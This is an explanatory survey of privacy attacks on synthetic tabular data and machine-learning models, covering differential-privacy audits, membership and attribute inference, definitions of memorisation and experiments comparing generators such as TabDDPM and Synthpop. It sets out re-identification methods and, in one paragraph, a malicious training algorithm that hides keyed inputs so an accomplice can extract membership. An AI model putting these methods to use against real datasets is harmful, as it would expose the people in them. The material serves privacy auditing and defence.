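Many data holders have no outside source for the ranges, especially if their data are unique. *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to estimate the ranges with differential privacy. The software counts the records in intervals that grow exponentially wider, adds noise to the counts, and sets the range by the outermost intervals whose noisy counts pass a threshold. One patient with an extreme value will rarely push an interval's count over the threshold, so the range usually excludes that value.

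They tested this on measurements of 4,898 wines, attacking a record with two values far above all the others. When PrivBayes or MST took the ranges directly from the private data, Stadler and colleagues' attack was almost perfect. When the researchers supplied the ranges or the software estimated them privately, with ε = 1 for preparing the data and ε = 1 for the generator, the attack did no better than guessing in all but one case. *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025) reports that private estimation reduced the synthetic data's usefulness by an average of 2.5% to 8%. This loss is much smaller than the errors in the Texas hospital charges would suggest, although the two studies measured usefulness differently.

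The attack stayed near chance even when the generator's ε was 1,000, as long as the ε for preparing the data remained at 1. It also stayed near chance at every ε tested when the target was a second record, unusual but within the range of the others. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the attack may be better at detecting badly chosen ranges than leaks in the generator. But they tested only two targets, with an attack that uses only statistics such as each column's minimum, maximum and mean. The result therefore does not show that a generator with ε = 1,000 is safe, and is a reason to use stronger attacks.

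Attacks that use counting queries can find people at much lower values of ε. Meeus and colleagues used one against PrivBayes on the UK census and Adult data, targeting the ten most isolated people in each dataset. The attack failed at ε = 1, still identified people at risk at ε = 10, and worked quite well at ε = 100. MAMA-MIA also did somewhat better than chance on randomly chosen people at ε = 10.

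An attacker may not need to know which generator the holder used. *TAMIS* tests its attacks designed for MST on PrivBayes. They failed at low ε, but at ε from 10 to 100 the best had an AUC only two to four percentage points below that of attacks designed for PrivBayes.

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, studied a different attack, in which the attacker fills in a person's missing fields. They found that the risk rose with ε up to about 10 and then levelled off. Raising ε from 10 to 1,000 changed the attack's score by at most about 3.5 percentage points for any of six generators. They explain that above 10 the generators lose more detail by simplifying the data than by adding noise. Raising ε in that range gives a data holder little extra accuracy, and the results for PrivBayes show that isolated people may still lose protection.

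### Why do attacks fall short of the limit?

Attacks on correctly written software usually do much worse than ε permits. Houssiau and colleagues measured this difference with the effective ε, the smallest value consistent with an attack's success:

effective ε = log max[(TPR − δ) / FPR, (1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)].

The attacker in the opening example had a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.20. With δ = 0, the two ratios are 3 and 2, so the effective ε is log 3, or about 1.1. If an attacker can consistently achieve those rates against a generator, the generator does not satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0.

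The researchers tested counting queries in an attack on MST with ε = 10, where the attacker knew all but one of the 500 training records. They generated 1,000 synthetic tables to train the attacks and 2,500 to test them. They used a tenth of the test tables to pick the best attack and its threshold, and the rest to estimate the effective ε, which had a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.39. In the formula, this interval corresponds to a ratio between 2.4 and 4, while ε = 10 allows a ratio of about 22,000.

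They offered three possible explanations:

- The privacy proof for MST may overstate how much it can leak.
- The proof may be exact for some pairs of datasets but not for this one, which they had chosen at random.
- A better attack may exist.

The test was also too small to confirm the full ε of 10. With about 2,250 tables left for the estimate, even an attack that made no mistakes could have established an effective ε of only about 6. This limit does not explain why the estimate was as low as 1.39.

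Later audits tested the explanations using datasets designed to expose the target. Annamalai and colleagues attacked MST at ε = 4 with access to the trained generator and established an effective ε of 3.10. When they had only the synthetic data, their estimate was zero. They concluded that existing attacks on synthetic tables were too weak.

The weakness came partly from how researchers set the threshold. Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026), in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, found that some methods of choosing it produce so many false alarms that the estimate falls to zero. They chose the threshold with the highest membership advantage instead. They trained 10,000 generators with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, half on ten identical records and half on the same ten plus an eleventh that differed in every column.

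Because MST and AIM add Gaussian noise, the researchers measured the leak with μ, the distance between two bell curves of standard deviation 1 that are as hard to tell apart as members and non-members. The noise limited μ to 0.45, and the main attack showed that it was at least 0.43. These values correspond to membership advantages of about 0.18 and 0.17. An attack that used only the synthetic data came equally close to the limit when the generators measured pairs of columns.

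The general formula allows an advantage of up to 0.47 at this ε and δ. Part of the gap that Houssiau and colleagues found may therefore come from summarising Gaussian noise with a single ε, which overstates how much the generator can leak. Their use of ordinary data probably contributes too, since the attacks come very close to the limit on extreme data.

Ganev and colleagues fixed in advance which marginals the generators measured, so their audit did not cover the step in which AIM chooses them from the data. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) reported a tight audit of a version of AIM that includes this step. More exact accounting also let this version add less noise for the same guarantee, which reduced the error in the marginals by an average of 3%.

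Outsiders are usually even further from the limit because they do not know the other training records. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) analyses an attacker who knows a pool of candidates but not which half of them the holder used. It describes an algorithm that has no finite ε, because changing one record in a known dataset can change the output with certainty. Yet this attacker can be right at most two-thirds of the time. A large ε can therefore be safe in practice, but only while attackers do not know the other records.

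A low effective ε also doesn't guarantee that everyone in the data is protected. Few real tables resemble ten identical records and one opposite record, but a person with rare values in many columns is closer to that extreme than a randomly chosen target is.

### What does the noise cost?

Stadler and colleagues argue that generators with enough noise to protect outliers produce data too inaccurate for many uses. The table adds PrivBayes and a larger training set to their comparison of classifiers that predict a patient's risk of death.

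| Classifier's training data | Accuracy, 1,000 patients | Accuracy, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| BayNet | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

With 1,000 patients, the noise put PrivBayes six percentage points below BayNet. With 5,000, the gap was only half a point, because the same amount of noise matters less when the counts are larger. Most of the remaining loss came from the Bayesian network's simplified model of the data. But ε = 10 is a weak guarantee, and stronger guarantees distort the data more. PrivBayes overstated the share of patients in one risk grade by 3 percentage points at ε = 10 and by up to 15.3 points at ε = 0.1.

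Stadler and colleagues also question whether a synthetic table is the right thing to release. If a data holder knows which statistics researchers need, it can publish those statistics with noise. Sampling a synthetic table from those noisy statistics adds further random error.

Supporters of differentially private synthetic data point to better generators such as MST and AIM, which did well in later comparisons. Golob and colleagues show how to attack generators based on marginals, but also describe them as producing the highest-quality synthetic tables. AIM lets the data holder specify which relationships matter most and concentrates its measurements on those. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) argues that differential privacy makes it possible to release behavioural health data publicly while keeping them highly useful.

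Stadler and colleagues did not test MST or AIM, so their results are weak evidence against using these generators for averages, common patterns and predictions about typical patients. Their objection is much stronger for research on rare cases. In one example, including a particular outlier in the real data raised the chance of a correct prediction about a similar patient by 0.19. With synthetic data from PrivBayes at ε = 1, the increase was only 0.02.

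A better generator cannot fully solve this problem. The researcher's predictions and the attacker's guesses both depend on the release, so the same limit applies to both. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of a correct prediction by at most 0.05, whatever the generator. A researcher can still learn about a rare condition if enough patients have it, but not from a single patient's record.

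Organisations already publish such data. Ganev and colleagues' paper on column ranges mentions releases based on Israel's register of live births, linked census and death records in the United Kingdom, and data on human trafficking held by the International Organization for Migration. It does not give ε for any of these releases, and without ε readers cannot tell how strong the guarantee is. Annamalai and colleagues call ε = 1 high privacy and ε = 4 moderate privacy, but the formula allows an advantage of 0.96 at ε = 4. People deciding whether to trust a release also need to know δ, whether ε covers replacing a record or only adding or removing one, and where the software got its column ranges.

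## How can memorisation be told apart from population structure?

Suppose a hospital publishes a synthetic table in which 70% of the older smokers from one town have lung disease. An insurer guesses that one of its customers, an older smoker from that town, has the disease, and is right. If the hospital had trained the generator without her record, the table would have shown almost the same rate, and the insurer would have made the same guess.

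No useful release can prevent this kind of inference. Shokri and colleagues discuss the Dalenius desideratum, an old ideal of statistical privacy under which applying a model to a person should reveal nothing new about them. Their counterexample is a model that reveals a strong correlation between people's visible traits and a genetic predisposition to a disease. The correlation becomes common scientific knowledge, and anyone can use it to guess whether a stranger has the predisposition, even if nobody collected that stranger's data.

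But the insurer's guess might also have been right because the customer's own record influenced the table. A correct guess is consistent with both explanations, so to tell them apart a researcher has to find out what the table would have looked like without her record.

### Copying, influence and population structure

A release can carry information about the customer in the following ways.

| | Example | If her record had been left out |
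|---|---|---|
| Copying | A row repeats her age, admission dates, diagnoses and bill | The row would almost certainly be missing |
| Influence without copying | A few more rows than expected share some of her rare values | The extra rows would disappear |
| Population structure | Smokers have a high rate of lung disease | The rate would hardly change |

Memorisation here means information about one record that a model contains only because that record was in its training data. It includes both copying of the record and the record's influence on the model.

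A single number can reflect both memorisation and population structure. If 140 of 200 smokers in the training data have the disease, the rate is 70%. Without the customer, who has the disease, it would be 139 out of 199, or 69.8%. Almost all of the published figure is therefore population structure. But if the table reproduced the rate exactly, an attacker who knew the other 199 diagnoses could work out hers from the difference of 0.2 percentage points.

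For classifiers, Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned the question of what would have happened without a record into a definition. For record i in a training set,

memorisation of i = Pr[correct label for i, trained with i] − Pr[correct label for i, trained without i].

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. If a classifier gives an unusual patient the right diagnosis 95% of the time when it has trained on her record and 30% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.65. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5. For a typical smoker the two probabilities might be 0.91 and 0.90, and the score would be close to zero however accurate the classifier was.

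Other authors reserve the word "memorisation" for information that someone can extract from the model. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, call this computational memorisation, and use "statistical memorisation" for the broader sense that includes influence. They give an example in which the two differ. Each of 1,000 records is a row of 40 random bits, divided into 20 pairs, and the published data shows only whether the two bits in each pair match.

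An attacker who holds someone's full record can compute the 20 answers and look for a matching row. A member always has a match, while a non-member matches any given row with probability 1 in 2^20. The chance of a false match anywhere in the release is therefore at most about 0.1%, which makes membership inference almost perfect. But for an attacker without the record, each of its bits is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

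Kaplan and colleagues ask whether such a release has memorised anything. The answer depends on the definition, so part of the disagreement about memorisation is about what the word means. Two researchers can both be right about the same model if one reports that it has memorised nothing, because no training record can be extracted, and the other reports that it has memorised a great deal, because membership attacks succeed. Hayes and colleagues came close to this situation in their experiments on language models, where their attack could detect texts that the model was extremely unlikely to repeat.

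The choice of word does not determine who is at risk. Kaplan and colleagues point out that an attacker with a long list of candidate records could use the same release to pick out all the real ones. An insurer's customer files are such a list. Kaplan and colleagues also stress that their definition covers only extraction and is not a definition of privacy.

### Why a sound membership test cancels population structure

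In the coin-toss game, the target is the same person whether the coin lands heads or tails, and only their membership changes. In the version by Yeom and colleagues, the attacker receives either a random training record or a fresh record from the same population. Before the attacker looks at the model, any given record is equally likely to have come from either source, so even someone who knew everything about the population would guess correctly only half the time. For example, smokers with lung disease may be common in the release, but they are just as common among non-members, so recognising them does not help.

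Yeom and colleagues draw the fresh record from the whole population, even though this occasionally picks a training record. If they excluded the members, a very common record would be less likely to appear among the non-members, and the attacker could exploit that difference without using the model.

A membership inference test fails to isolate memorisation when members and non-members come from different populations. Suppose the members are patients from 2019, the non-members are patients from 2021, and the hospital introduced a new diagnosis code in 2020. An attacker can then separate many of them by the code alone. The early tests on language models had this fault because the non-member texts were newer than the member texts.

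Running the attack without the release is only a partial check, because the attacker may need the release to learn which group the members resemble, for instance that the training data contain no new codes. A stricter check is to train a classifier on labelled records from both groups, without access to the model, and see whether it can tell the groups apart. If it can, a successful attack is no longer evidence of memorisation. The attack might still harm people, since learning that someone attended a particular clinic can be sensitive, but leaving out one person's record would not prevent that harm.

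### Attribute inference needs a control group

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and tries to guess a missing field. Population structure helps the attacker guess correctly about everyone, so its effect does not cancel out by itself here. A researcher cannot tell how much of a 70% success rate comes from memorisation without also knowing how often the attacker would have been right about people whose records the holder did not use.

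Stadler and colleagues build this comparison into their measure. They remove the sensitive field from the target's record and give the attacker the rest, along with the published table. If the field is a category, the attacker trains a random forest on the table to predict it from the other fields. The challenger repeats the game with and without the target in the training data, and the attacker's advantage is

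advantage = Pr[correct guess | target in] − Pr[correct guess | target out].

The formula explains why, in the earlier result on race, the attacker had little advantage against one Texas patient even with the real hospital data. When the known fields match only one real row, the attacker can read the patient's race from it and is always right. The advantage can then be small only if the attacker is also nearly always right without the patient's record, because other people's records are enough to infer the patient's race.

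A different baseline can give a very different impression. In this invented example, an attacker guesses whether people have lung disease.

| What the attacker has | Whom the guess concerns | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Anyone | 60% |
| The release | People outside the training data | 76% |
| The release | People in the training data | 78% |

Compared with having no release, the attacker gains 18 percentage points on people in the training data and 16 on people outside it. The 16 points common to both groups come from population structure, so only the remaining 2 are evidence of memorisation.

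Yeom and colleagues considered both baselines and chose to compare against outsiders. They argued that if the model has learned only a general trend, the attacker's success comes from a pattern that already existed in the population. However, an attacker can raise the score on their measure by deliberately guessing badly about outsiders. They accepted this because the attacker can only do so by recognising who is an outsider, which is itself a leak of membership.

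Golob and colleagues use the same kind of control to test synthetic tables. They run an attack on people in the training data and on a separate group from the same population, and subtract:

memorisation gap = success on training records − success on held-out records.

Their measure of success gives more weight to correct guesses of rare values, so an attacker cannot score well by always guessing the most common one. The test needs only one trained generator, whereas Stadler and colleagues must train generators with and without each target. But their design gives a result for a particular person, while the memorisation gap is an average over two groups of different people.

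Golob and colleagues go too far in interpreting a gap near zero to mean that every successful guess would have happened without the target's record. The gap is an average, so it could be near zero even if the release exposes a few people badly. It also depends on the attack. A random forest trained to predict income from age and education learns general patterns, and it may miss a trace of one person that counting queries would find.

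A release with a small gap can still cause harm, as Golob and colleagues acknowledge. If an insurer correctly infers that a customer has a disease, she suffers the same consequences whether or not her record was used. The gap only helps show whether leaving her record out would have protected her.

### Comparing an attack with itself

The same idea applies to attackers who try to reconstruct any part of a dataset. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a collection of photographs that always includes the Mona Lisa. An attacker who "recovers" the Mona Lisa from an image generator has achieved nothing, since anyone could have guessed it was there.

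Earlier definitions compared every attack with the best guess someone could make without seeing the generator. In this example, that guess is the Mona Lisa, and it is always right. No attack can beat a baseline of 100%, so even an attacker who recovered a private photograph of an ordinary citizen would not count as successful.

Cohen and colleagues instead make each attack its own baseline. Let S be the real dataset and T a fresh dataset from the same source. The attacker sees only the output of an algorithm trained on S and produces a guess z. The algorithm is "narcissus resilient" if, for every attacker,

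Pr[z is correct for S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[z is correct for T] + δ.

The criterion is named after Narcissus, who fell in love with his own reflection. To violate it, an attacker must produce guesses that are right about the real dataset and usually wrong about a fresh one. A guess of the Mona Lisa is right about both, as is the statement that most older smokers in the town have lung disease. A guess that reproduces a private photograph is right only about the real dataset. If the dataset is a list of random bits and the attacker names k of them, the guess would be right about a fresh list with probability 2^(−k), so the baseline falls as the attacker tries to recover more bits.

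Cohen and colleagues can express both differential privacy and resistance to membership inference in this form by choosing what counts as a correct guess. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) takes a similar approach and derives tighter limits for differentially private algorithms. The memorisation gap approximates the criterion in practice, but only for the attacks that someone runs.

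### How far does overfitting explain membership leaks?

Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to expose membership. Suppose the model's loss is never more than B. Their attacker looks up the loss on the target record and guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B. Averaged over training sets and targets, the attacker's advantage is exactly

advantage = generalisation error / B.

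If a classifier's loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, its generalisation error is the gap between its training and test accuracy. This attacker therefore has an advantage of 0.30 against a classifier that is 99% accurate on its training data and 69% accurate on new data. The attacker needs no shadow models, and the proof holds for any type of classifier.

A model that predicts a number can leak in the same way through the spread of its errors. Yeom and colleagues assume that the errors on training records and on new records each follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that the attacker knows both spreads. If the spread is twice as wide for new records, their formula gives an advantage of 0.32.

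A model can leak membership without overfitting, as a deliberately malicious training algorithm shows. The algorithm uses secret keys to turn each training record into several inputs that look meaningless, and trains the model to return a prearranged answer to each. An accomplice with the keys can generate the inputs for any target and check the answers. If each answer is a single yes or no and there are ten keys, a non-member passes by chance about once in a thousand times. The model behaves almost exactly as a normally trained one would on ordinary records, so its generalisation error barely changes.

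The proof requires that a record's input fields determine its label and that fresh draws from the population rarely repeat a training record. Yeom and colleagues also trained image classifiers in a similar way and found that the classifiers could store the hidden information with little loss of accuracy. Overfitting is not necessary for membership inference because generalisation error measures the average loss on ordinary inputs, and a model can store information about its training records without noticeably changing that average.

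### Detecting a person from averages

Membership can leak even from a list of averages, with no model at all. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to help forensic scientists determine whether a suspect's DNA was in a sample from many people. Their method uses positions in the genome where people commonly have one of two variants. At each position j, let Y_j be the share of the person's two copies that are variant A, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. Let M_j be the share in the mixture and P_j the share in a reference population. They compute

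D_j = |Y_j − P_j| − |Y_j − M_j|,

which is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. They then divide the average of D_j over all s positions by its standard error:

T = average(D) / (standard deviation(D) / √s).

Suppose variant A makes up 30% of the copies in the population and the person has two copies of it. Adding this person to 999 others who match the population raises A's share of the mixture from 0.3000 to 0.3007. That shift of 0.0007 is much smaller than the variation of about 0.01 that comes from the random choice of the other people, so one position can't show whether the person is in the mixture. But if 50,000 positions behaved like this one and varied independently, the shifts would add up to 35 and the random variation to only about 2.3.

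Homer and colleagues tested the method on eight laboratory mixtures and detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. They also recognised that their result applied to medical research. Genetic studies of disease often published the average frequency of each variant among patients, assuming that averages would not reveal individuals. Anyone with a patient's genome could use those averages to learn that the patient had the disease.

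The test depends on a well-matched reference population. If variant A has a frequency of 32% among people with the mixture's ancestry and 30% in the reference population, that difference is nearly 30 times the shift in the example. People of that ancestry would tend to be closer to the mixture at many positions even if it contained none of their DNA. The test would then report population structure as membership. Homer and colleagues therefore recommend matching the reference population carefully or choosing positions whose frequencies differ little between populations.

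*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) traces how theorists developed this idea. Sankararaman and colleagues treated the attack as a statistical test and derived the best possible version for exact averages. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, and later Dwork and colleagues, showed that attacks can also succeed on inaccurate averages, whatever caused the errors.

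Gaucher and colleagues explain these attacks with a simple score. Let a be the list of d published averages, μ the true population averages and z the target's values. Leaving out a cap that simplifies the proof, the score is

score(z) = (a₁ − μ₁)(z₁ − μ₁) + … + (a_d − μ_d)(z_d − μ_d).

Subtracting μ removes the population structure. If the published averages equalled the population averages exactly, every score would be zero. But the data holder does not know μ and has only a sample of n people. The sample's averages are shifted slightly towards the people in it, and no calculation from the sample can reliably correct for this.

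In the simplest model, every attribute is independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the release contains the averages of d attributes over n people, with a typical error of α. Non-members' scores average 0, with a standard deviation of at most α√d, while members' scores average about d/n. The attack therefore works when d is well above both n and α²n². With 1,000 people, an error of 0.1 and 100,000 averages, members score about 100 on average, and non-members' scores have a standard deviation of at most 32. With only 1,000 averages, these figures fall to 1 and 3.2, so the scores don't reliably separate members from non-members.

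A data holder can defeat the attack by publishing fewer averages, making them less accurate or including more people. Changing how the noise is added does not help if the averages remain as accurate. This limit on accuracy is nearly exact, because differentially private algorithms can publish averages with an error of about √d/n, close to the error at which the attack stops working.

This result assumes that the attacker knows the population averages, and it guarantees only that the attack finds some of the members, with a fixed chance of success. Genome data suit the theory because they have far more attributes than people. A hospital table with 15 columns and 1,000 patients has too few attributes, at least if the attacker uses only the column averages. Researchers have proved related results for releases that preserve the relationships between columns, where 100 columns supply 5,050 separate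 statistics. But the proofs assume particular distributions, so they do not show how much an ordinary synthetic table leaks.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that one family of these attacks, based on fingerprinting codes, infers membership but does not reconstruct records. They describe algorithms that publish accurate averages under the same conditions and provably resist extraction. Accurate averages may therefore require memorisation in the broad sense without requiring any copying.

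### Why learning from rare cases may require memorisation

Feldman's theory explains why memorisation can be useful to an honest model builder. He imagines a population of many small groups, such as bird species photographed from particular angles. In a long-tailed population, a few groups are common and many are rare, so a large dataset contains many groups with only one example each.

Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images has only one picture of such a group. The group might make up one in 50,000 of all images, in which case it will probably appear again and the model should learn its label. Or it might make up one in five million, and learning the label would be almost worthless. One picture is not enough to determine which is true. An algorithm that ignores such pictures will miss the useful ones, so the best strategy is to learn the labels of all of them. If the other images give no clue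 to a label, the model can learn it only by memorising it.

Feldman proved a lower limit on the cost of ignoring these examples:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples not learned).

The quantity τ depends on how common rare groups are. For example, Feldman considers 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common group is a tenth as frequent as the most common. With 50,000 training examples, about 17% are the only one from their group. He calculates that an algorithm that fails to learn these examples will have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best algorithm, which is wrong about 15% of the time if there are ten equally common classes.

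The argument assumes that the algorithm is not given the groups' frequencies in advance and cannot predict a single example's label from the rest of the data. It also assumes that learning one example improves predictions about others in its group. Memorisation brings little benefit if a simple rule predicts the label, or if rare groups make up very little of the population.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites experiments on images and text that support the theory, but says it is unclear how far the formal results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples may also help models handle new combinations of rare features.

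Feldman's result also implies that strong differential privacy lowers a classifier's accuracy, because it prevents the classifier from memorising individual labels. He cites an experiment in which private training lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, but only from 99.2% to 98% on simpler images of handwritten digits. The theory predicts that accuracy can drop more for rare groups.

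The theorem is about classifiers, so it does not prove that a good synthetic table must expose its outliers. A table for studying common diseases may not need to preserve one unusual patient. The nearest parallel is the conflict Stadler and colleagues found between hiding an unusual patient and letting researchers learn from that patient's case.

### Why more training data reduces the average leak

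*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2022) offers an explanation for Chen and colleagues' finding that GANs are easier to attack when they have less training data. The paper assumes an attacker who can draw unlimited samples from the generator and so knows its distribution exactly. The attacker receives one record and must decide whether it is a random member of the training set or a fresh draw from the population.

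The proof relies on an assumption about training, namely that the probability of ending up with a particular generator falls exponentially with its total loss on the training records. Lin and colleagues show that, to someone who has seen the trained generator, a random training record then has the same distribution as the generator's own output. The attacker's problem becomes one of telling generated records from real ones. If r is the total variation distance between the two distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of records, then

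advantage ≤ r and AUC ≤ 1/2 + r − r²/2.

An attacker can infer little about membership from a generator that closely matches the population. At r = 0.1, the AUC cannot exceed 0.595. A generator that only copied its training records could have an r close to 1, and the formula would then barely limit the AUC.

For GANs, Lin and colleagues prove that the limit on r shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training records, if the network can represent the population well and training finds a nearly optimal solution. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as many records. For example, a limit of 0.1 with 1,000 records would become 0.05 with 16,000, and the highest possible AUC would fall from 0.595 to 0.549.

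Lin and colleagues also prove that the samples satisfy a weak form of differential privacy without any added noise. Its δ grows in proportion to the number of published rows divided by the number of training records. This rate is no better than that of publishing the same number of real records chosen at random, which would completely expose everyone selected. They therefore recommend adding deliberate protection.

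They admit that their assumption about training is unlikely to hold strictly, and the formulas contain constants that are hard to measure, so a data holder cannot use them to certify a release. The limit on membership inference is an average over all training records, which makes it compatible with Feldman's argument about rare cases. As a dataset grows, most people gain lookalikes and become harder to detect, but in a long-tailed population some new records will be the only ones of their kind.

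## Do the experiments show memorisation or population structure?

Golob and colleagues measured the memorisation gap between training records and held-out records for thirteen ways of making a release, to find out how much of an attack's success comes from memorisation.

### Filling in a hidden income

The researchers drew five separate samples of 1,000 people from the Adult census data and used every method to make a release from each sample. The attacker knows 14 of a person's 15 fields and guesses whether the person earns over $50,000. To guess, the attacker trains three models on the release: a random forest, a neural network, and a rule that copies the income of the most similar released record. The researchers applied these models to people inside and outside the training sample and averaged the results.

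For a yes-or-no field such as high income, the rarity-weighted score is the average of the attacker's accuracy on high earners and on low earners, so an attacker who guesses "low" for everyone scores 50.

| Release | Score, people in the training data | Score, people outside it | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | +20.0 | +17.6 to +22.4 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | +13.5 | +10.9 to +16.1 |
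| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | +13.1 | +10.8 to +15.3 |
| ARF | 65.9 | 63.6 | +2.3 | −3.2 to +7.8 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | +1.6 | −2.4 to +5.7 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | +0.5 | −1.9 to +2.9 |
| TVAE (a variational autoencoder) | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 | −1.6 to +1.4 |

The six differentially private generators, with ε from 1 to 1,000, had gaps between −0.1 and +2.1 points. Only the three gaps above 13 points were significantly different from zero.

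Cell suppression and rank swapping edit real records instead of generating new ones. Cell suppression deletes the rows of people whose combination of key fields is too rare and publishes the other rows unchanged. Rank swapping exchanges numbers such as age and working hours between people with similar values and leaves the other columns unchanged. An attacker who knows 14 fields can often find the target's own row in such a release and read the income from it. The large gaps for these two methods confirm that the test can detect a leak. TabDDPM, the diffusion model, had a gap as large as rank swapping's even though it generates all of its rows.

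CTGAN had a small gap, but an attacker with its release scored about 51 on everyone, so the release contained almost no usable information about how income depends on the other fields. It revealed little about its training records in this test, and it would also be nearly useless to a researcher studying income.

### Why Synthpop and TabDDPM differ only on members

On people outside the training data, the attacker scored 72.1 with Synthpop, 72.9 with TabDDPM and 72.8 with cell suppression, which publishes real rows. About 73 is therefore probably the highest score these attacks can reach when inferring a stranger's income from 1,000 real records. Both generators preserve the relevant patterns well enough for the attacker to reach it, so that part of the attacker's success comes from population structure.

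The difference appears with people in the training data, where the score rises to 86.4 for TabDDPM but only to 73.7 for Synthpop. Golob and colleagues suggest that a powerful model like TabDDPM memorises individuals whose combination of values is rare. It then produces rows that resemble a real person in the 14 known fields and have the same income.

To fill each column of a new row, Synthpop uses a decision tree to find a group of similar real people, then copies the value from one of them at random. The values in a row therefore usually come from many different people. Even if a synthetic row matches someone on most of the known fields, its income may well be somebody else's. This would explain the small gap, but the experiment did not test the explanation.

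Golob and colleagues describe TabDDPM's gap as eight times Synthpop's, but that ratio is very uncertain because Synthpop's gap could be anywhere from below zero to 5.7. The experiment does establish that TabDDPM memorised far more about people's incomes than Synthpop did, although the two revealed about the same amount about strangers.

### TabDDPM with more training data

They also attacked TabDDPM releases made from larger samples. The attacker knew only some basic facts about each person and had to fill in all the other fields. The table shows the random forest's scores on health survey data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An attacker who always guesses the most common value would score about 42.

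| Release | 1,000 training records | 100,000 training records |
|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 75.1 | 47.7 |
| Synthpop | 46.9 | 47.3 |
| Cell suppression | 58.6 | 87.1 |

These are raw scores on people in the training data, not memorisation gaps, so they include population structure. A generator should learn population structure better from 100,000 records than from 1,000, but TabDDPM's score fell by 27 points and ended almost equal to Synthpop's. Most of its high score with the small sample was therefore probably memorisation. On the Adult data, the score fell from 48.6 with 1,000 records to 38.9 with 10,000.

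As in the Vector Institute's experiments, some of the improvement may come from less training on each record. TabDDPM trained for 200,000 steps regardless of dataset size, so it processed each person's record much less often when the dataset included more people.

Cell suppression became riskier with more data. In a larger dataset, more people have a combination of key fields that is common enough not to be deleted, so more real rows appear in the release unchanged.

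The attack can work much better on some people than on others, which the averages don't show. Golob and colleagues picked out the 10% of people with the most unusual known fields among 10,000 Adult records. With TabDDPM, the attack scored 3.4 times as high on them as on everyone else. It scored 8.4 on American Indian and Alaska Native people, who make up 1.1% of the data, and 1.2 on white people. These scores weight each person's values by their rarity, so they are not comparable with those in the tables. With Synthpop, the attack did equally well on unusual and ordinary people.

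### Do membership attacks find the same people?

An attacker can turn this kind of attack into a membership attack by taking a complete candidate record, hiding some of its fields, guessing them from the release, and checking the guesses against the true values. The more accurate the guesses, the more likely the candidate is to be a member. Golob and colleagues compared this attack with simpler ones that measure the distance from the candidate to the nearest synthetic record.

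Broadly the same releases leaked under each attack. The attacks separated members from non-members best when the release came from cell suppression or rank swapping, less well with TabDDPM, and hardly at all with the differentially private generators.

The two attacks agreed much less about individuals. For TabDDPM, the researchers ranked 10,000 members by each attack and found 3,269 people in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Unrelated rankings would put about 5,000 people in opposite halves, so these two are related but far from interchangeable. The people whom only the distance attack ranked highly were mostly typical, with rare hidden values and a near-copy in the release. Those whom only the other attack ranked highly were more often unusual, with common hidden values and no close copy.

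Golob and colleagues conclude that the second group consists of unusual people whom TabDDPM had modelled without copying. But this ranking included only members, and common values are easy to guess whether or not the person is a member. Some of these people probably ranked highly because of population structure. Comparing members with non-members gives better evidence. In that comparison, the attack that fills in fields had an AUC of 0.71 for people with unusual known fields and 0.63 for the rest.

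### If Synthpop has no gap, why can attackers detect its members?

Synthpop's memorisation gap of 1.6 points seems to conflict with the shadow-model experiments of Meeus and colleagues, whose attack detected the ten most isolated people in a census sample with a mean AUC of 0.879. Part of the difference comes from the dataset. The gap was measured on the Adult data, where the same attack on Synthpop had a lower mean AUC of 0.804, though that is still a serious leak.

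One possible explanation is that the gap is an average over 1,000 people, while the AUC describes ten people chosen because they were likely to be exposed. Suppose that Synthpop completely reveals the incomes of 50 people in 1,000 and nothing extra about the others. The attacker's score on those 50 would rise from about 72 to 100, but the average would rise by only 1.4 points. The measured gap of 1.6 is consistent with one person in twenty being fully exposed, and also with nobody being exposed. Golob and colleagues acknowledge that their average can hide a few memorised people.

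But the difference between averages and outliers cannot be the whole explanation. When Guépin and colleagues attacked randomly chosen people in a fixed dataset of 1,000 Adult records, the mean AUC against Synthpop was 0.60, or 0.79 for an attacker who knew all the other records. So membership attacks detect an effect of ordinary people's records on Synthpop's output, while the income attack detects almost none.

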